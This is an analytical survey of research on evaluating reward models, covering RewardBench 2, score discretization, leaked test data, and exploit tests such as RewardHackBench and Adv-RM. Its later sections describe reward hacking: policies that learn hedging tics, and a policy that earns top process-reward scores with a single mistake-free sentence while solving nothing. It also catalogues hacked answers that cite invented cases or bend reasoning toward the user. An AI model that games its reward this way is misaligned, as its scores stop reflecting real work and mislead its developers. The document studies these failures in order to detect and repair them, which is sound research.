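*REWARDBENCH 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the original RewardBench with a harder test. Most earlier benchmarks for reward models reused prompts from popular tests of language models. The possible overlap makes it hard to claim that a benchmark predicts performance on those tests. About 70% of the new benchmark's prompts are previously unpublished questions that real users typed into chatbots. The team compared all the prompts with twenty widely used tests and found no overlap.

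In five of the six domains, each prompt has one correct answer and three wrong ones, and the reward model must give the correct one the highest score. Guessing succeeds 25% of the time, compared with 50% when there are only two answers. If a reward model had a 90% chance of ranking the correct answer above each wrong one, and the three comparisons were independent, it would get the whole prompt right only 73% of the time.

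| Domain | Prompts | What makes an answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | It contains errors, in the judgement of two language models |
| Precise instruction following | 160 | It breaks a checkable rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Math | 183 | The result is incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | It complies with a request that a model should decline |
| Focus | 495 | It responds to a slightly altered version of the prompt |
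| Ties | 102 | It is incorrect, while several other answers are correct |

When the benchmark was released in June 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, a general language model that the team prompted to act as a judge, had the highest average score at 77.2%. The best scalar reward model, QRM-Gemma-2-27B, averaged 76.7%, with domain scores ranging from 95.8% on safety to 37.2% on precise instruction following. The language models had a small advantage because the team tried two ways of prompting each one and reported the better result. By June 2026, the best average had reached 84%, according to *Discretizing Reward Models*.

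The leading models on the first RewardBench scored 20 or more points lower on the second. Harder questions explain some, but possibly not all, of that drop. Malik and colleagues also trained many reward models without tuning them to either benchmark. Scores on the two versions correlated more closely for these models than for other developers' models, which suggests that some developers had fitted their models to the first version. They also found that scores on the second version predict best-of-n results well but reinforcement learning results only roughly.

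The Ties domain covers questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow", which has seven correct answers. Its score has two parts. The accuracy part is the share of prompts on which every correct answer outscores every wrong one. The margin part is the share on which the gap between the lowest correct answer and the highest wrong one is larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct answers. The final score is

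$$\text{Ties} = 0.6 \times \text{accuracy} + 0.4 \times \text{margin}$$

Suppose a reward model scores the correct answers red, green and blue at 5, 4 and 3, and the wrong answer brown at 2.5. The prompt passes on accuracy because every correct answer outscores brown, but it fails on margin because the gap between blue and brown (0.5) is smaller than the gap between red and blue (2). If brown scored −1, the prompt would pass on both.

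The overall score is the unweighted average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count for a sixth of it. *Discretizing Reward Models* gives their weight as a sixteenth, which doesn't match this rule.

### Scores for equally good answers

The margin rule allows large score differences between correct answers, as long as the gap to the wrong answers is larger. Whether this is harmless depends on how the scores are used. In reinforcement learning, any difference in score between two sampled answers pushes the policy towards one of them. *Discretizing Reward Models*, by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Meta, therefore replaces accuracy with two separate measures.

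Suppose the answers to a prompt fall into a limited number of quality classes, and write u(a) for the class of answer a. Write r(a) for its score, and ε for a tolerance, the largest score difference that a tester is willing to ignore. For two randomly drawn answers a and b, discriminative ability D and specificity Spec are

$$D(\varepsilon) = P\big(r(a) > r(b) + \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) > u(b)\big)$$

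$$\mathrm{Spec}(\varepsilon) = P\big(|r(a) - r(b)| \le \varepsilon \;\big|\; u(a) = u(b)\big)$$

Oversensitivity is 1 − Spec(ε). A larger tolerance raises specificity and lowers discriminative ability, because some real differences now count as ties too.

The paper's example is the prompt "Name a winner at Wimbledon 2019". These are scores from Skywork V1, a widely used reward model, for seven of the eight answers:

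| Answer | Title won in 2019 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Novak Djokovic | Men's singles | −1.3 |
| Barbora Strýcová | Women's doubles | −1.7 |
| Hsieh Su-wei | Women's doubles | −8.2 |
| Juan Sebastián Cabal | Men's doubles | −15.4 |
| Jack Sock | None | −18.8 |
| Robert Farah | Men's doubles | −19.3 |
| Martina Hingis | None | −21.9 |

Strýcová and Hsieh won their title together, but their scores differ by 6.5. Cabal and Farah also won as a pair, but Farah scores lower than Sock, who did not win a title.

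With a tolerance of 3, Djokovic, Strýcová, Hsieh, Cabal and the women's singles champion, Simona Halep, each beat both wrong answers. Farah fails both comparisons because he is below Sock and only 2.6 above Hingis. The result is 10 successes in 12 comparisons, or the 83.3% that the paper reports for discriminative ability.

Specificity uses the 15 pairs of correct answers and the one pair of wrong answers. Among the answers in the table, only Djokovic and Strýcová are within 3 points of each other. Halep can be that close to at most two other winners, so at most three of the 16 pairs (18.75%) count as ties. The paper reports 25%, or four pairs, which requires counting Sock and Hingis as tied although their scores differ by 3.1. A tolerance of 3.2 would be consistent with both of the paper's percentages. For a second reward model, ArmoRM, the published scores exactly reproduce the reported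 7 successes in 12 and 3 ties in 16 at a tolerance of 0.008.

### How accuracy combines the two measures

In its most general form, accuracy is the chance that the scores of two random answers stand in the same relation as their qualities, with ties in quality included. There are three ways to get a pair right. The answers can be equally good and have equal scores, a can be better and score higher, or b can be better and score higher. The last two cases are mirror images and have the same conditional probability, D(0). Weighting each case by how often it occurs gives

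$$\text{Accuracy} = P\big(u(a)=u(b)\big)\cdot \mathrm{Spec}(0) \;+\; P\big(u(a)\neq u(b)\big)\cdot D(0)$$

The seven answers in the table form 21 pairs. In 10 of them one answer is better, and the scores rank nine of those correctly, so D(0) is 90%. In the other 11 the answers are equally good, but no two scores are identical, so Spec(0) is zero. Accuracy is therefore 9/21, or 43%. A benchmark that leaves out equally good pairs would give an accuracy of 90%.

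### Perfect ranking with oversensitive scores

Oversensitivity doesn't require any ranking mistakes. The paper assumes that a score is the sum of a part that depends on quality and a part η that doesn't:

$$r(a) = s\,u(a) + d + \eta(a), \qquad |\eta(a)| < s/2$$

Here s is the distance between the average scores of neighbouring quality classes, and d is a constant. The irrelevant parts of two scores always differ by less than s, so they can't put a worse answer above a better one. With s = 10, for example, bad answers might score between −5 and 5 and good ones between 5 and 15, so every good answer outscores every bad one. But two answers equal in quality can score 6 and 14, a gap four times as large as the gap between a good answer that scores 6 and a bad one that scores 4.

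If η is equally likely to take any value in its range and the tolerance is measured in units of s, then D(ε) = 1 − ε²/2 for neighbouring classes and Spec(ε) = ε(2 − ε):

| Tolerance ε | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminative ability | 100% | 99.5% | 87.5% | 77.8% |
| Specificity | 0% | 19.0% | 75.0% | 88.9% |
| Mean of the two | 50% | 59.3% | 81.3% | 83.3% |

No tolerance brings the mean above 83.3%. A threshold at 5, which turns every higher score in the example into 1 and every other score into 0, brings both measures to 100%. The paper calls this kind of rounding to a few levels discretization.

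A bounded error is a convenient assumption, so the appendix repeats the analysis with a bell-shaped error, which can occasionally be large. With this error, the original scores rank some answers wrongly, and adding a threshold increases the number of mistakes. If neighbouring classes are four standard deviations apart, the threshold lowers discriminative ability at zero tolerance from 99.8% to 95.5%, but raises specificity from zero to 95.6%. The paper proves that the mean of the two measures improves at every tolerance below one unit of s. However, the proof uses a threshold halfway between the two classes, and a developer would need to know already which answers are good to place it there.

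η looks like random noise in these formulas, but it is a fixed function of the answer. If a reward model slightly favours a certain turn of phrase, the preference recurs on every prompt and the policy can learn it. This qualifies the argument of Razin and colleagues that training needs high reward variance. Variance between answers of different quality helps the policy improve, while variance between equally good answers teaches it irrelevant habits.

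### Four reward models on the Ties prompts

The team measured the two properties on real reward models using the Ties prompts, treating all correct answers to a prompt as equally good and all wrong answers as equally bad. Treating wrong answers as equally bad is debatable, because some are closer to the truth than others. The team rescaled the scores for each prompt and set the tolerance at 10% of the spread. The table gives results for the original scores and after clustering, the paper's method for rounding scores without known thresholds.

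| Reward model | Scores | Discriminative ability | Specificity | Mean | Standard Ties score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | Original | 99.2 | 42.4 | 70.8 | 80.2 |
| | Clustered | 97.4 | 52.5 | 74.9 | 69.8 |
| Skywork V2 | Original | 98.1 | 45.2 | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| | Clustered | 96.0 | 50.4 | 73.2 | 56.7 |
| GRM | Original | 97.0 | 41.4 | 69.2 | 67.7 |
| | Clustered | 82.6 | 78.5 | 80.6 | 45.1 |
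| ArmoRM | Original | 93.3 | 35.4 | 64.4 | 49.4 |
| | Clustered | 85.4 | 56.0 | 70.7 | 43.7 |

Skywork V1 separates correct answers from wrong ones almost perfectly, but in more than half of the pairs where both answers should get the same score, it gives them noticeably different scores.

The clustering method works on a batch of answers to one prompt:

1. Score each answer. Then score it four more times with a random 2% of the network's units switched off, a technique called Monte Carlo dropout. The standard deviation of the four scores serves as a rough measure of the reward model's uncertainty.
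2. For each pair of answers, calculate the probability that their scores really differ by less than a chosen amount Δ, treating each score as a normal distribution with the standard deviation from step 1.
3. Merge answers into clusters, as long as this probability exceeds a minimum p* for every pair within a cluster.
4. Order the clusters by average score and replace the scores with whole numbers, so that every answer in a cluster gets the same reward.

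For example, suppose three answers score 12, 9 and −6, each with a standard deviation of 2, and that Δ is 10 and p* is 0.8. The probability is 99% for the first two answers and below 5% when either is paired with the third. The first two form one cluster and the third forms another, so the rewards become 2, 2 and 1.

The team chose Δ and p* for each reward model using only 13 handwritten prompts. They found that twelve dropout samples worked no better than three, so the uncertainty estimate may contribute little, and merging scores within a fixed distance of each other might work as well. They compared clustering with clipping extreme scores, averaging the dropout samples and splitting each batch at its median, but not with this simpler rule.

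The two scoring methods differ most on GRM. Clustering raises its mean from 69.2 to 80.6 but lowers its standard Ties score from 67.7 to 45.1. The drop comes from the accuracy part of the standard score, which falls from 83.3% to 35.3%, while the margin part rises from 44.1% to 59.8%. The accuracy part requires every correct answer to score higher than every wrong one, so a prompt fails if even one wrong answer is in the same cluster as a correct one.

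Neither score is right for every purpose. Best-of-n returns a single answer, so it gains nothing from equal scores among good answers and does worse when a wrong answer ties for first place. Reinforcement learning can benefit from equal scores, but clustering has a drawback there too. After clustering, GRM no longer separates about one in six pairs of better and worse answers, a larger loss than the "modest" one the paper describes. The mean also gives both measures equal weight, so a reward model that scored every answer the same would get 50.

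The paper's figures for Skywork V1 are also inconsistent. The main results give 97.4 for discriminative ability and 52.5 for specificity after clustering, but an appendix gives 98.2 and 43.6 for the same default setting. The mean of the appendix figures is 70.9, practically the same as the 70.8 without clustering.

### Training on clustered scores

The better test is whether policies improve. In the first experiment, the researchers planted a known flaw by training reward models on two kinds of preference pairs. In most pairs, one answer followed the prompt's instructions and the other didn't. In the remaining 10% or 20%, the answers were equally correct, but the preferred one used hedging words such as "possibly" and "maybe".

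Policies trained on the original scores first got better at following instructions and then got worse. With 20% hedging pairs, hedging came to dominate the answers. Given a riddle whose answer is a casino, the policy began with a slightly hesitant answer and by step 112 was repeating "possibly due to" in sentence after sentence. The policy trained on clustered scores settled on a sensible answer by step 64. Clipping extreme scores worked well with 10% hedging pairs but failed badly with 20%.

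In the second experiment, the team trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with GRPO on 60,000 prompts, half of them from real chatbot users, using the four public reward models and no answer checker. They ran each combination three times with a weak and a strong drift penalty. Before training, the policy scored 47.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems. These are the average scores afterwards:

| Reward model | Weak penalty, original | Weak penalty, clustered | Strong penalty, original | Strong penalty, clustered |
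|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork V1 | 48.0 | 49.6 | 51.9 | 52.6 |
| Skywork V2 | 50.1 | 47.8 | 51.6 | 33.4 |
| GRM | 39.5 | 45.9 | 48.5 | 49.0 |
| ArmoRM | 19.1 | 38.0 | 20.8 | 45.1 |

Across MATH and two other tests, clustering beat the original scores by more than one standard deviation in 10 of 24 comparisons, and the paper reports no significant losses. One standard deviation is a lenient threshold with three runs per setting. Skywork V2's drop from 51.6 to 33.4 doesn't count as a significant loss because one of the three runs collapsed, which made the standard deviation very large. Clustering helped most where training on the original scores did serious damage, as with ArmoRM. But in half of the MATH comparisons, the policy trained on clustered scores still scored lower than before training.

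All of these runs used one base model and one training algorithm, GRPO. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which enlarges even meaningless score differences, so it should benefit more than most algorithms from removing them. The theory also assumes that scores rise linearly with quality and that the error has the same spread in every quality class, which the paper considers unlikely in practice. The paper also acknowledges that coarser scores might slow learning and limit how good the policy eventually gets.

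### Testing reward models where they disagree

A fixed test set includes many pairs of answers that every good reward model ranks correctly, and these pairs can't show which model is better. *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions* (Luo, Cao and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for the pairs on which two reward models differ most. It takes prompts from six public benchmarks, rewrites them into harder variants to reduce the risk that a reward model has seen them, and samples 1,000. Language models from a pool of 20 write five answers to each prompt, and ten reward models score every answer.

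The team rescaled each reward model's scores to run from 0 to 1. If s′ is a rescaled score, the disagreement between reward models A and B over two answers a₁ and a₂ is

$$\Big|\big[s'_A(a_1) - s'_A(a_2)\big] - \big[s'_B(a_1) - s'_B(a_2)\big]\Big|$$

If reward model A favours the first answer by 0.6 and reward model B favours the second by 0.3, their disagreement is 0.9. For each of the 45 pairs of reward models, the team selected the 10 cases with the largest disagreement, 450 in total. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged which answer was better. A reward model won a case if it agreed with the judge and its opponent didn't. The team used a Bradley-Terry fit to turn the wins into a ranking.

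| Rank | Reward model | Agreement with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 91.6% |
| 2 | QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 74.8% |
| 3 | Reward-Model-Mistral-7B-instruct-unified | 65.3% |
| 4 | URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B | 49.9% |
| 5 | ArmoRM-Llama3-8B-v0.1 | 48.3% |
| 6 | Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.1% |
| 7 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 37.6% |
| 8 | Reward-Model-Deberta-v3-large-v2 | 36.7% |
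| 9 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 26.0% |
| 10 | Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 24.9% |

When two reward models prefer different answers, the judge must agree with exactly one of them, so the average agreement has to be close to 50%. It is 49.9% here, and it would be about the same if all ten reward models were excellent or all were terrible. The percentages are therefore not accuracies in the usual sense. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B came last because the judge usually sided against it in its sharpest disagreements with other models, which doesn't mean that it gets three-quarters of ordinary comparisons wrong.

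Luo and colleagues report substantial changes from the RewardBench 2 ranking and call this model the most striking case. But five of the ten models also appear in the results that Malik and colleagues published at release, and their order is almost the same in both, except that the top two swap places and so do the bottom two. The RM-Bench ranking differs more. Its leader in 2024, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, comes sixth here, and the Mistral model in third place here ranked seventeenth on RM-Bench.

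The ranking is fairly robust to the choice of judge. On 200 of the cases, Claude agreed with Gemini 2.5 Pro 95.0% of the time and with the majority vote of three human researchers 94.5% of the time. Five repetitions with different prompts and answers produced nearly the same ranking, whereas rankings from randomly chosen cases were much less stable.

Agreement between judges doesn't show that one answer was clearly better, since the judge couldn't declare a tie. In one published case, the question is what happens if a lemming jumps off a cliff. Both answers explain that mass suicide by lemmings is a myth and trace it to a 1958 Disney film. A Skywork model scored the shorter answer higher, while the judge preferred the more comprehensive one. Luo and colleagues classify this as length bias in the reward model, but it could equally be a difference in taste over two good answers. If many of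 the 450 cases are like this, the competition partly measures whether a reward model favours detail as the judge does.

The team also used 4,500 cases of this kind to train a reward model based on ArmoRM. They report that its RewardBench 2 average rose from 56.8% to 59.9%, but the six domain scores they list average 58.0%, so the gain appears to be about 1.2 points. The Ties score rose by 7.1 points and the Focus score fell by 5.4.

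### Leaked test data

Another weakness of every benchmark described so far is that its questions and answers are public, so they can end up in a reward model's training data. Wang, a reward-model researcher, raised this issue after the release of Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B-40M in July 2025. This 8-billion-parameter scalar reward model was trained on 40 million preference pairs, while earlier ones typically used fewer than 100,000. It set records on several benchmarks, including RMB, where the top score rose from 74% to 89%.

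Wang found several things suspicious. The developers didn't release the training data. They also didn't train any policies with the reward model, so its usefulness for RLHF was unknown. The model improved on both RewardBench 2 and the human-preference part of Preference Proxy Evaluations, although scores on the two benchmarks normally have a correlation of only 0.03. On JudgeBench, which consists of difficult reasoning questions, the reward model roughly matched OpenAI's o3-mini-high, even though it returns a number in a single step and o3-mini-high first writes thousands of words of reasoning.

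Nathan Lambert, who co-created RewardBench, had already found that the benchmark overlapped with the training data of an earlier Skywork model, which led the benchmark at the time. The overlap seemed accidental and came from a public dataset. The Skywork team then released a second version of the data without the examples that shared long word sequences with the test. Such filters miss paraphrases and can miss multiple-choice questions with the options in a different order.

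Without access to the data, Wang devised an indirect test. The 154 knowledge questions in JudgeBench all end with an instruction to repeat the letter of the chosen option five times, as in "KKKKK". This has no bearing on which answer is correct. Wang deleted the instruction from the prompts and the repeated letters from the answers, then measured accuracy again:

| Skywork version | Built on | Points lost | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
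|---|---|---|---|---|
| V2-40M | Llama 3.1 8B | 13.6 | 80.5% | 66.9% |
| V2 | Qwen3 8B | 5.9 | 69.5% | 63.6% |
| V0.2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.8 | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| V0.1 | Llama 3.1 8B | 5.5 | 58.5% | 53.0% |
| V2 | Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 | 74.7% | 70.1% |

After the deletion, the 40M model answered about 21 fewer questions correctly, while the others answered seven to nine fewer. The 40M model also lost its lead over the V2 model with less training data. This is good evidence that the 40M model had adapted to the form of these questions, but weaker evidence that it had memorised their answers. Every model got worse, so the deletion may also have made the questions harder for reasons unrelated to leakage. Wang calls the test imperfect and says the model possibly, but not definitely, trained on benchmark data.

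The leak might also have happened earlier, when the underlying language model was trained. With identical preference data, the reward model built on Llama 3.1 scored 13.4 points higher on RM-Bench than the one built on Qwen3, a newer model, possibly because Llama 3.1's training data included related material.

The Skywork V2 model that came last in Luo and colleagues' discrepancy competition was the version without the 40M label, which lost the fewest points in Wang's test. Its poor ranking therefore doesn't confirm Wang's result and needs another explanation, such as a preference for shorter answers.

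Wang's broader argument about incentives holds even if this model's developers did nothing wrong. Developers who publish all their training data can be caught including test questions, while those who publish only the finished model run little risk of this. Leaderboards that rank both together favour the less transparent developers, and honest ones may eventually stop competing. New prompts only postpone the problem, because RewardBench 2 published its new prompts along with the answers.

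Wang suggests that leaderboards label each model by how much its developers have disclosed, and that some benchmarks keep their data private. Private data would be harder to game, but outsiders couldn't check it for wrong labels or repeat an experiment like the one with the five letters. Wang's third suggestion is to train the same policy with each reward model and compare the results. This avoids test questions altogether, but Wang considers it very expensive.

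## Exploit tests: measuring gameability

The labelled test sets described so far mostly contain ordinary mistakes, such as a wrong fact or an ignored instruction. Exploit tests use bad answers designed to score well. Some use a fixed set of known tricks, so every reward model scores the same answers. Others search for answers that a particular reward model overrates.

Passing a fixed test set shows that a reward model resists the set's tricks in the forms tested. The results are comparable between models, but they don't cover tricks that the set's developers didn't think of. A search can find new tricks, and a single verified success proves that a flaw exists. If a search finds nothing, it may have been too weak or too short. A search's success rate also doesn't show how common the flaw is in ordinary answers, because the search deliberately looks for bad cases. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and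 Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies on evaluation and safety, makes the same point about safety tests for language models and recommends combining repeatable test sets with searches that adapt to the model.

### RewardHackBench, a fixed set

*HARVE* includes RewardHackBench, a fixed set of 1,203 pairs, each with one good and one hacked answer. For 784 pairs on law, policy and compliance, two lawyers wrote or revised the questions and good answers, starting from legal benchmarks and examples written by language models. GPT-5-mini then rewrote each good answer, keeping its length and structure but adding one flaw. Three law students checked the pairs under the lawyers' supervision. The hacked answers are on average 1.01 times as long as the good ones, which largely rules out length as an explanation for failures. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older benchmark of instruction following.

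In one published pair, a tenant with a mouldy flat asks how to fight an eviction, and the hacked answer cites a fake court case. The hacked answer also leaves out the good answer's advice to respond to the court on time and look for legal aid, so the two answers differ in more than the intended flaw.

The benchmark's measure, the gold-preference rate, is accuracy on these pairs. Ties count as failures, so a reward model that gave every answer the same score would get 0%, and one that scored at random would get about 50%.

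The team tested eight open scalar reward models on 967 of the pairs and kept the rest for developing a repair. These are the lowest and highest rates among the eight models for each type of flaw:

| What the hacked answer does | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| **Law, policy and compliance** | | |
| Cites invented court cases | 33.9% | 98.4% |
| Restates the answer in heavier legal jargon | 60.9% | 87.0% |
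| Adds citations that don't support the point | 46.3% | 95.5% |
| Leaves out one element of a legal test | 45.7% | 78.6% |
| Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 87.1% | 100% |
| Bends the reasoning towards what the user wants | 51.4% | 98.6% |
| Replaces the answer with disclaimers | 64.3% | 98.6% |
| Removes hedges such as "likely" | 21.4% | 77.1% |
| **General (LLMBar)** | | |
| Answers a similar but different prompt | 44.8% | 90.3% |
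| Follows an altered instruction | 43.5% | 95.7% |
| States wrong facts confidently | 61.7% | 80.9% |
| Contains naturally occurring flaws | 88.0% | 95.0% |
| Reads well but ignores the instruction, by design | 43.5% | 87.0% |

All eight models handled LLMBar's naturally occurring flaws well, but each scored below 70% on at least one type of designed flaw. A model that does well on ordinary mistakes may therefore still be easy to trick.

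GRM-Llama-3.2, a model with 3 billion parameters, had the worst result. It scored only 21.43% on answers stripped of their hedges, ranking 15 of 70 pairs correctly. Random guessing would average 50%, so the model must give higher scores to something about the hacked versions. The obvious explanation is their false certainty, but it may also be GPT-5-mini's wording, since GPT-5-mini rewrote only the hacked answers. A control in which GPT-5-mini rewrites the good answer without adding a flaw would separate the two explanations.

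The jargon pairs are also debatable, because their hacked answers keep the legal content and change only the wording. A low rate may therefore partly reflect a preference about style.

The average over all 967 pairs ranges from 67.53% for a Skywork model with 0.6 billion parameters to 84.07% for one with 8 billion. Size explains only part of the difference. The 20-billion-parameter InternLM2 model beat the 1.8-billion-parameter version by 10 points but was 3 points behind a Skywork model with 3 billion parameters. Two models with 8 billion parameters were 12 points apart. The paper states that the largest model did worse on most types of flaw than the 3-billion-parameter Skywork model and the top-scoring one. But in the paper's results table, the largest model is ahead of each of them on six types, behind on five and level on two. Its lower average comes mainly from the off-topic answers,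 which make up almost a quarter of the pairs.

### Editing the last layer

The paper's repair, also called HARVE, changes only the last layer of the reward model. This layer computes the score from the hidden state h, a long list of numbers in which the network represents the prompt and answer. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results, so r = w·h. HARVE looks for directions in h that distinguish successful hacks from good answers, and makes the weights less sensitive to them:

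1. For each reward model, pick the three or four types of professional flaw on which it does worst.
2. For each type, find the training pairs in which the hacked answer outscores the good one. On average there were about nine such pairs out of 20, and sometimes only three.
3. Average the difference between the hidden states of the hacked and good answers over these pairs. This gives one direction for each type of flaw.
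4. Calculate Pw, the part of the weights that lies along these directions, and subtract a multiple of it:

$$w_{\text{new}} = w - \alpha P w$$

With α = 1, the last layer ignores the directions. The team chose values between 1.1 and 2.5, so the edited reward models penalise features they used to reward. If a feature along one of these directions used to add 2 points to the score, it subtracts 0.5 points at α = 1.25 and 3 points at α = 2.5.

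On the targeted flaws, the paper reports an average gain of 21.1 percentage points, although its results table gives 24.0. The edit also beat fine-tuning on the same training pairs for all eight models. On the other types of flaw, however, the rate fell slightly for three models, by 0.4, 1.6 and 1.9 points, although the text reports a rise for all eight. On RM-Bench, one model's score fell by 7.0 points in programming and another's fell by 7.4 points in maths.

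The RM-Bench average rose for seven models and stayed about the same for the eighth, but the team used only RM-Bench's hard comparisons, in which the right answer is the plainer one. A model that penalises polish should do better on these, but it could do worse on easy comparisons, where the right answer is more polished. The team also considered RM-Bench results when choosing α, so those results aren't an independent check. It didn't train any policy with the edited reward models.

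### Training a language model to find exploits

The lawyers and their language model had to know which flaws to plant. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method that finds flaws automatically. It uses reinforcement learning to train a language model, the adversary, to write answers that a target reward model overrates.

Simply training the adversary for high scores isn't enough, because many high-scoring answers really are good. Adv-RM therefore uses a second reward model as a rough check on quality. The adversary earns the most for answers that the target scores above a threshold and the second model scores very low. If r₁ is the target's score, r₂ the second model's score and T(x) the target's average score for ordinary answers to the prompt, the adversary's reward is

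$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \begin{cases} r_1(x,y) - \lambda\, r_2(x,y) & \text{if } r_1(x,y) > T(x) \\ r_1(x,y) - C & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The constant C is large enough that any answer below the threshold gets a lower reward than any answer above it. The team rescaled both reward models to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and tried values of λ between 8 and 12. Suppose λ is 10 and the threshold is 0. An answer that scores 0.5 with the target and −3 with the second model gets a reward of 30.5, while one that scores 2 with both gets −18. The adversary therefore learns to write answers that score slightly above average with the target and very low with the second model.

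Bukharin and colleagues define success in two ways. The standard criterion requires the target and the gold reward to rank a pair of answers in opposite orders. Two similar answers can meet it by chance, so the strict criterion requires a single answer that the target scores above the average for ordinary answers and the gold reward scores at least 1.96 standard deviations below average. The paper describes this cutoff as the bottom 5%, but in a normal distribution it is the bottom 2.5%.

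In the first experiment, the gold reward was a 70-billion-parameter reward model, and the target and the second model were smaller models trained on its labels in different orders. The adversary met the strict criterion on all 128 test prompts. Replacing words with synonyms, an older attack on language classifiers, met it on none. A policy trained on the target's scores for three times as long as was useful met it on only 1.3% of the prompts, because it mostly kept writing good answers with minor quirks such as too much formatting.

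The team then attacked three leading public reward models. With no gold reward available, they asked people and two language models to judge the pairs, using the standard criterion:

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The three judges disagree widely about the second target. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that the attacks may have fooled the language models too. The scoring rule may also have contributed to the disagreement, because a language model's judgement counted only if the model chose the same answer with the pair shown in both orders. The human figures come from only 50 pairs per target.

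Each reward model had its own weakness. The Skywork model gave high scores to answers that repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron to long answers with gibberish in the middle, and the largest Nemotron to text without punctuation. Attacks on the Skywork model had only weak effects on other models, and attacks on one Nemotron model didn't work on the other. A fixed test set made from one model's exploits could therefore miss another model's worst flaws.

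To fix this, the team added about 1,000 pairs to the training data, each with an ordinary answer preferred over one of the adversary's, and trained a new reward model. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. The RewardBench score rose from 83.29% to 83.99%, but the team had used RewardBench to choose which version of each model to keep. The procedure took 672 GPU hours, compared with 224 for ordinary RLHF. Adding more than about 1,000 adversarial answers made the trained policies worse, possibly because the answers were too similar.

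The attack's failure after two rounds shows only that this kind of search no longer works. Adv-RM can't recognise a bad answer that both reward models overrate, and models with similar training data are likely to share such errors. Disagreement between the two models is also informative only in extreme cases. It correlated at −0.70 with the gold reward among the adversary's answers, but at only −0.05 among ordinary ones.

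### Process reward models for mathematics

The remaining exploit tests concern process reward models for mathematics, which score reasoning steps for correctness. These models are easier to test because a program can check the final answer, but the results may not apply to reward models trained on human preferences.

*Reward Under Attack* examines three such models. Besides the style invariance and logic sensitivity in the first section, it has two more criteria for robustness. Adding optimised text to a wrong solution shouldn't raise the score, and when a policy trains on the scores, its true accuracy should rise as the scores do.

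Edits that preserved the meaning moved the scores by 0.04 or less on average. To test logic sensitivity, the team had GPT-4o damage solutions or their questions in several ways. These are the average changes on a scale from 0 to 1:

| Change | Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Skywork-o1-Open-PRM-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in the question no longer match the solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| The reasoning includes a false assumption | −0.78 | −0.15 |
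| The solution belongs to a different question | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| The question is missing | −0.07 | −0.20 |

The Skywork model barely reacted to false assumptions. The results for mismatched questions are unclear. According to the paper's discussion, Skywork reliably penalised the mismatch, typically by about 0.8, and Qwen mostly missed it, but the averages show a larger drop for Qwen than for Skywork.

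The team used each reward model's gradients to search for text that would raise the scores of eight flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for school pupils. They then added the same text to eight other flawed solutions. With 100 optimised tokens, the average score from Skywork's 1.5-billion-parameter model rose from 0.31 to 0.92 on these new solutions. With the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model, it rose by only 0.06, and with Qwen it fell by 0.04. The paper concludes that Qwen resists optimisation, but a better search might still succeed, since this one left Qwen's average below its starting point even on the eight solutions used for the search.

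### When the score rises and accuracy doesn't

To compare the scores with true accuracy, the team trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME problems with GRPO, using only a process reward model's scores as the reward. With the small Skywork reward model, the average score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while the share of correct answers peaked at 3–4%. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy dropped to zero. The policy had learned to write a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step, which scored well because this reward model is designed to detect mistakes and the sentence contains none.

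Both reward models are gameable, since they gave high scores to solutions that were almost all wrong. The policy's low accuracy is weaker evidence against them. Such a small policy hardly ever solves an AIME problem, so training had few correct solutions to reinforce and might not have improved it much even with a perfect reward. A comparison run that rewarded correct final answers would show how much improvement was possible.

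The team rephrased the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics to find out what the policy had learned from the Skywork model. On a new set of problems, the original policy scored 0.246, the trained one scored 0.641, and the rephrased solutions scored 0.472. Rephrasing removed 0.169 of the 0.395 gain, or 43%, which the paper attributes to style. The remaining 57% may reflect better reasoning, but it may also come from wrong steps that still look convincing after rephrasing.

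Rephrasing ordinary solutions changed the scores of the 7-billion-parameter Skywork model by only 0.02 on average. The training run used the 1.5-billion-parameter version, so the comparison isn't exact, but it illustrates how a reward model might pass a test on ordinary text and still have a stylistic weakness that a policy can exploit.

### Exploit gain

Shihab and Afrin (2026), in *Quality-Diversity Stress Tests for Process Reward Models*, measure the size of each exploit. They start with a correct solution x, apply an edit τ, and check both final answers. If q is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and S is the reward model's score for the whole solution, the exploit gain is

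$$\ell(x,\tau) = \mathbb{1}\{q(x)=1,\; q(\tau(x))=0\}\cdot\max\{0,\; S(\tau(x)) - S(x)\}$$

If the edit turned a right answer into a wrong one, the gain is the rise in score. The gain is zero if the answer is still right or the score didn't rise.

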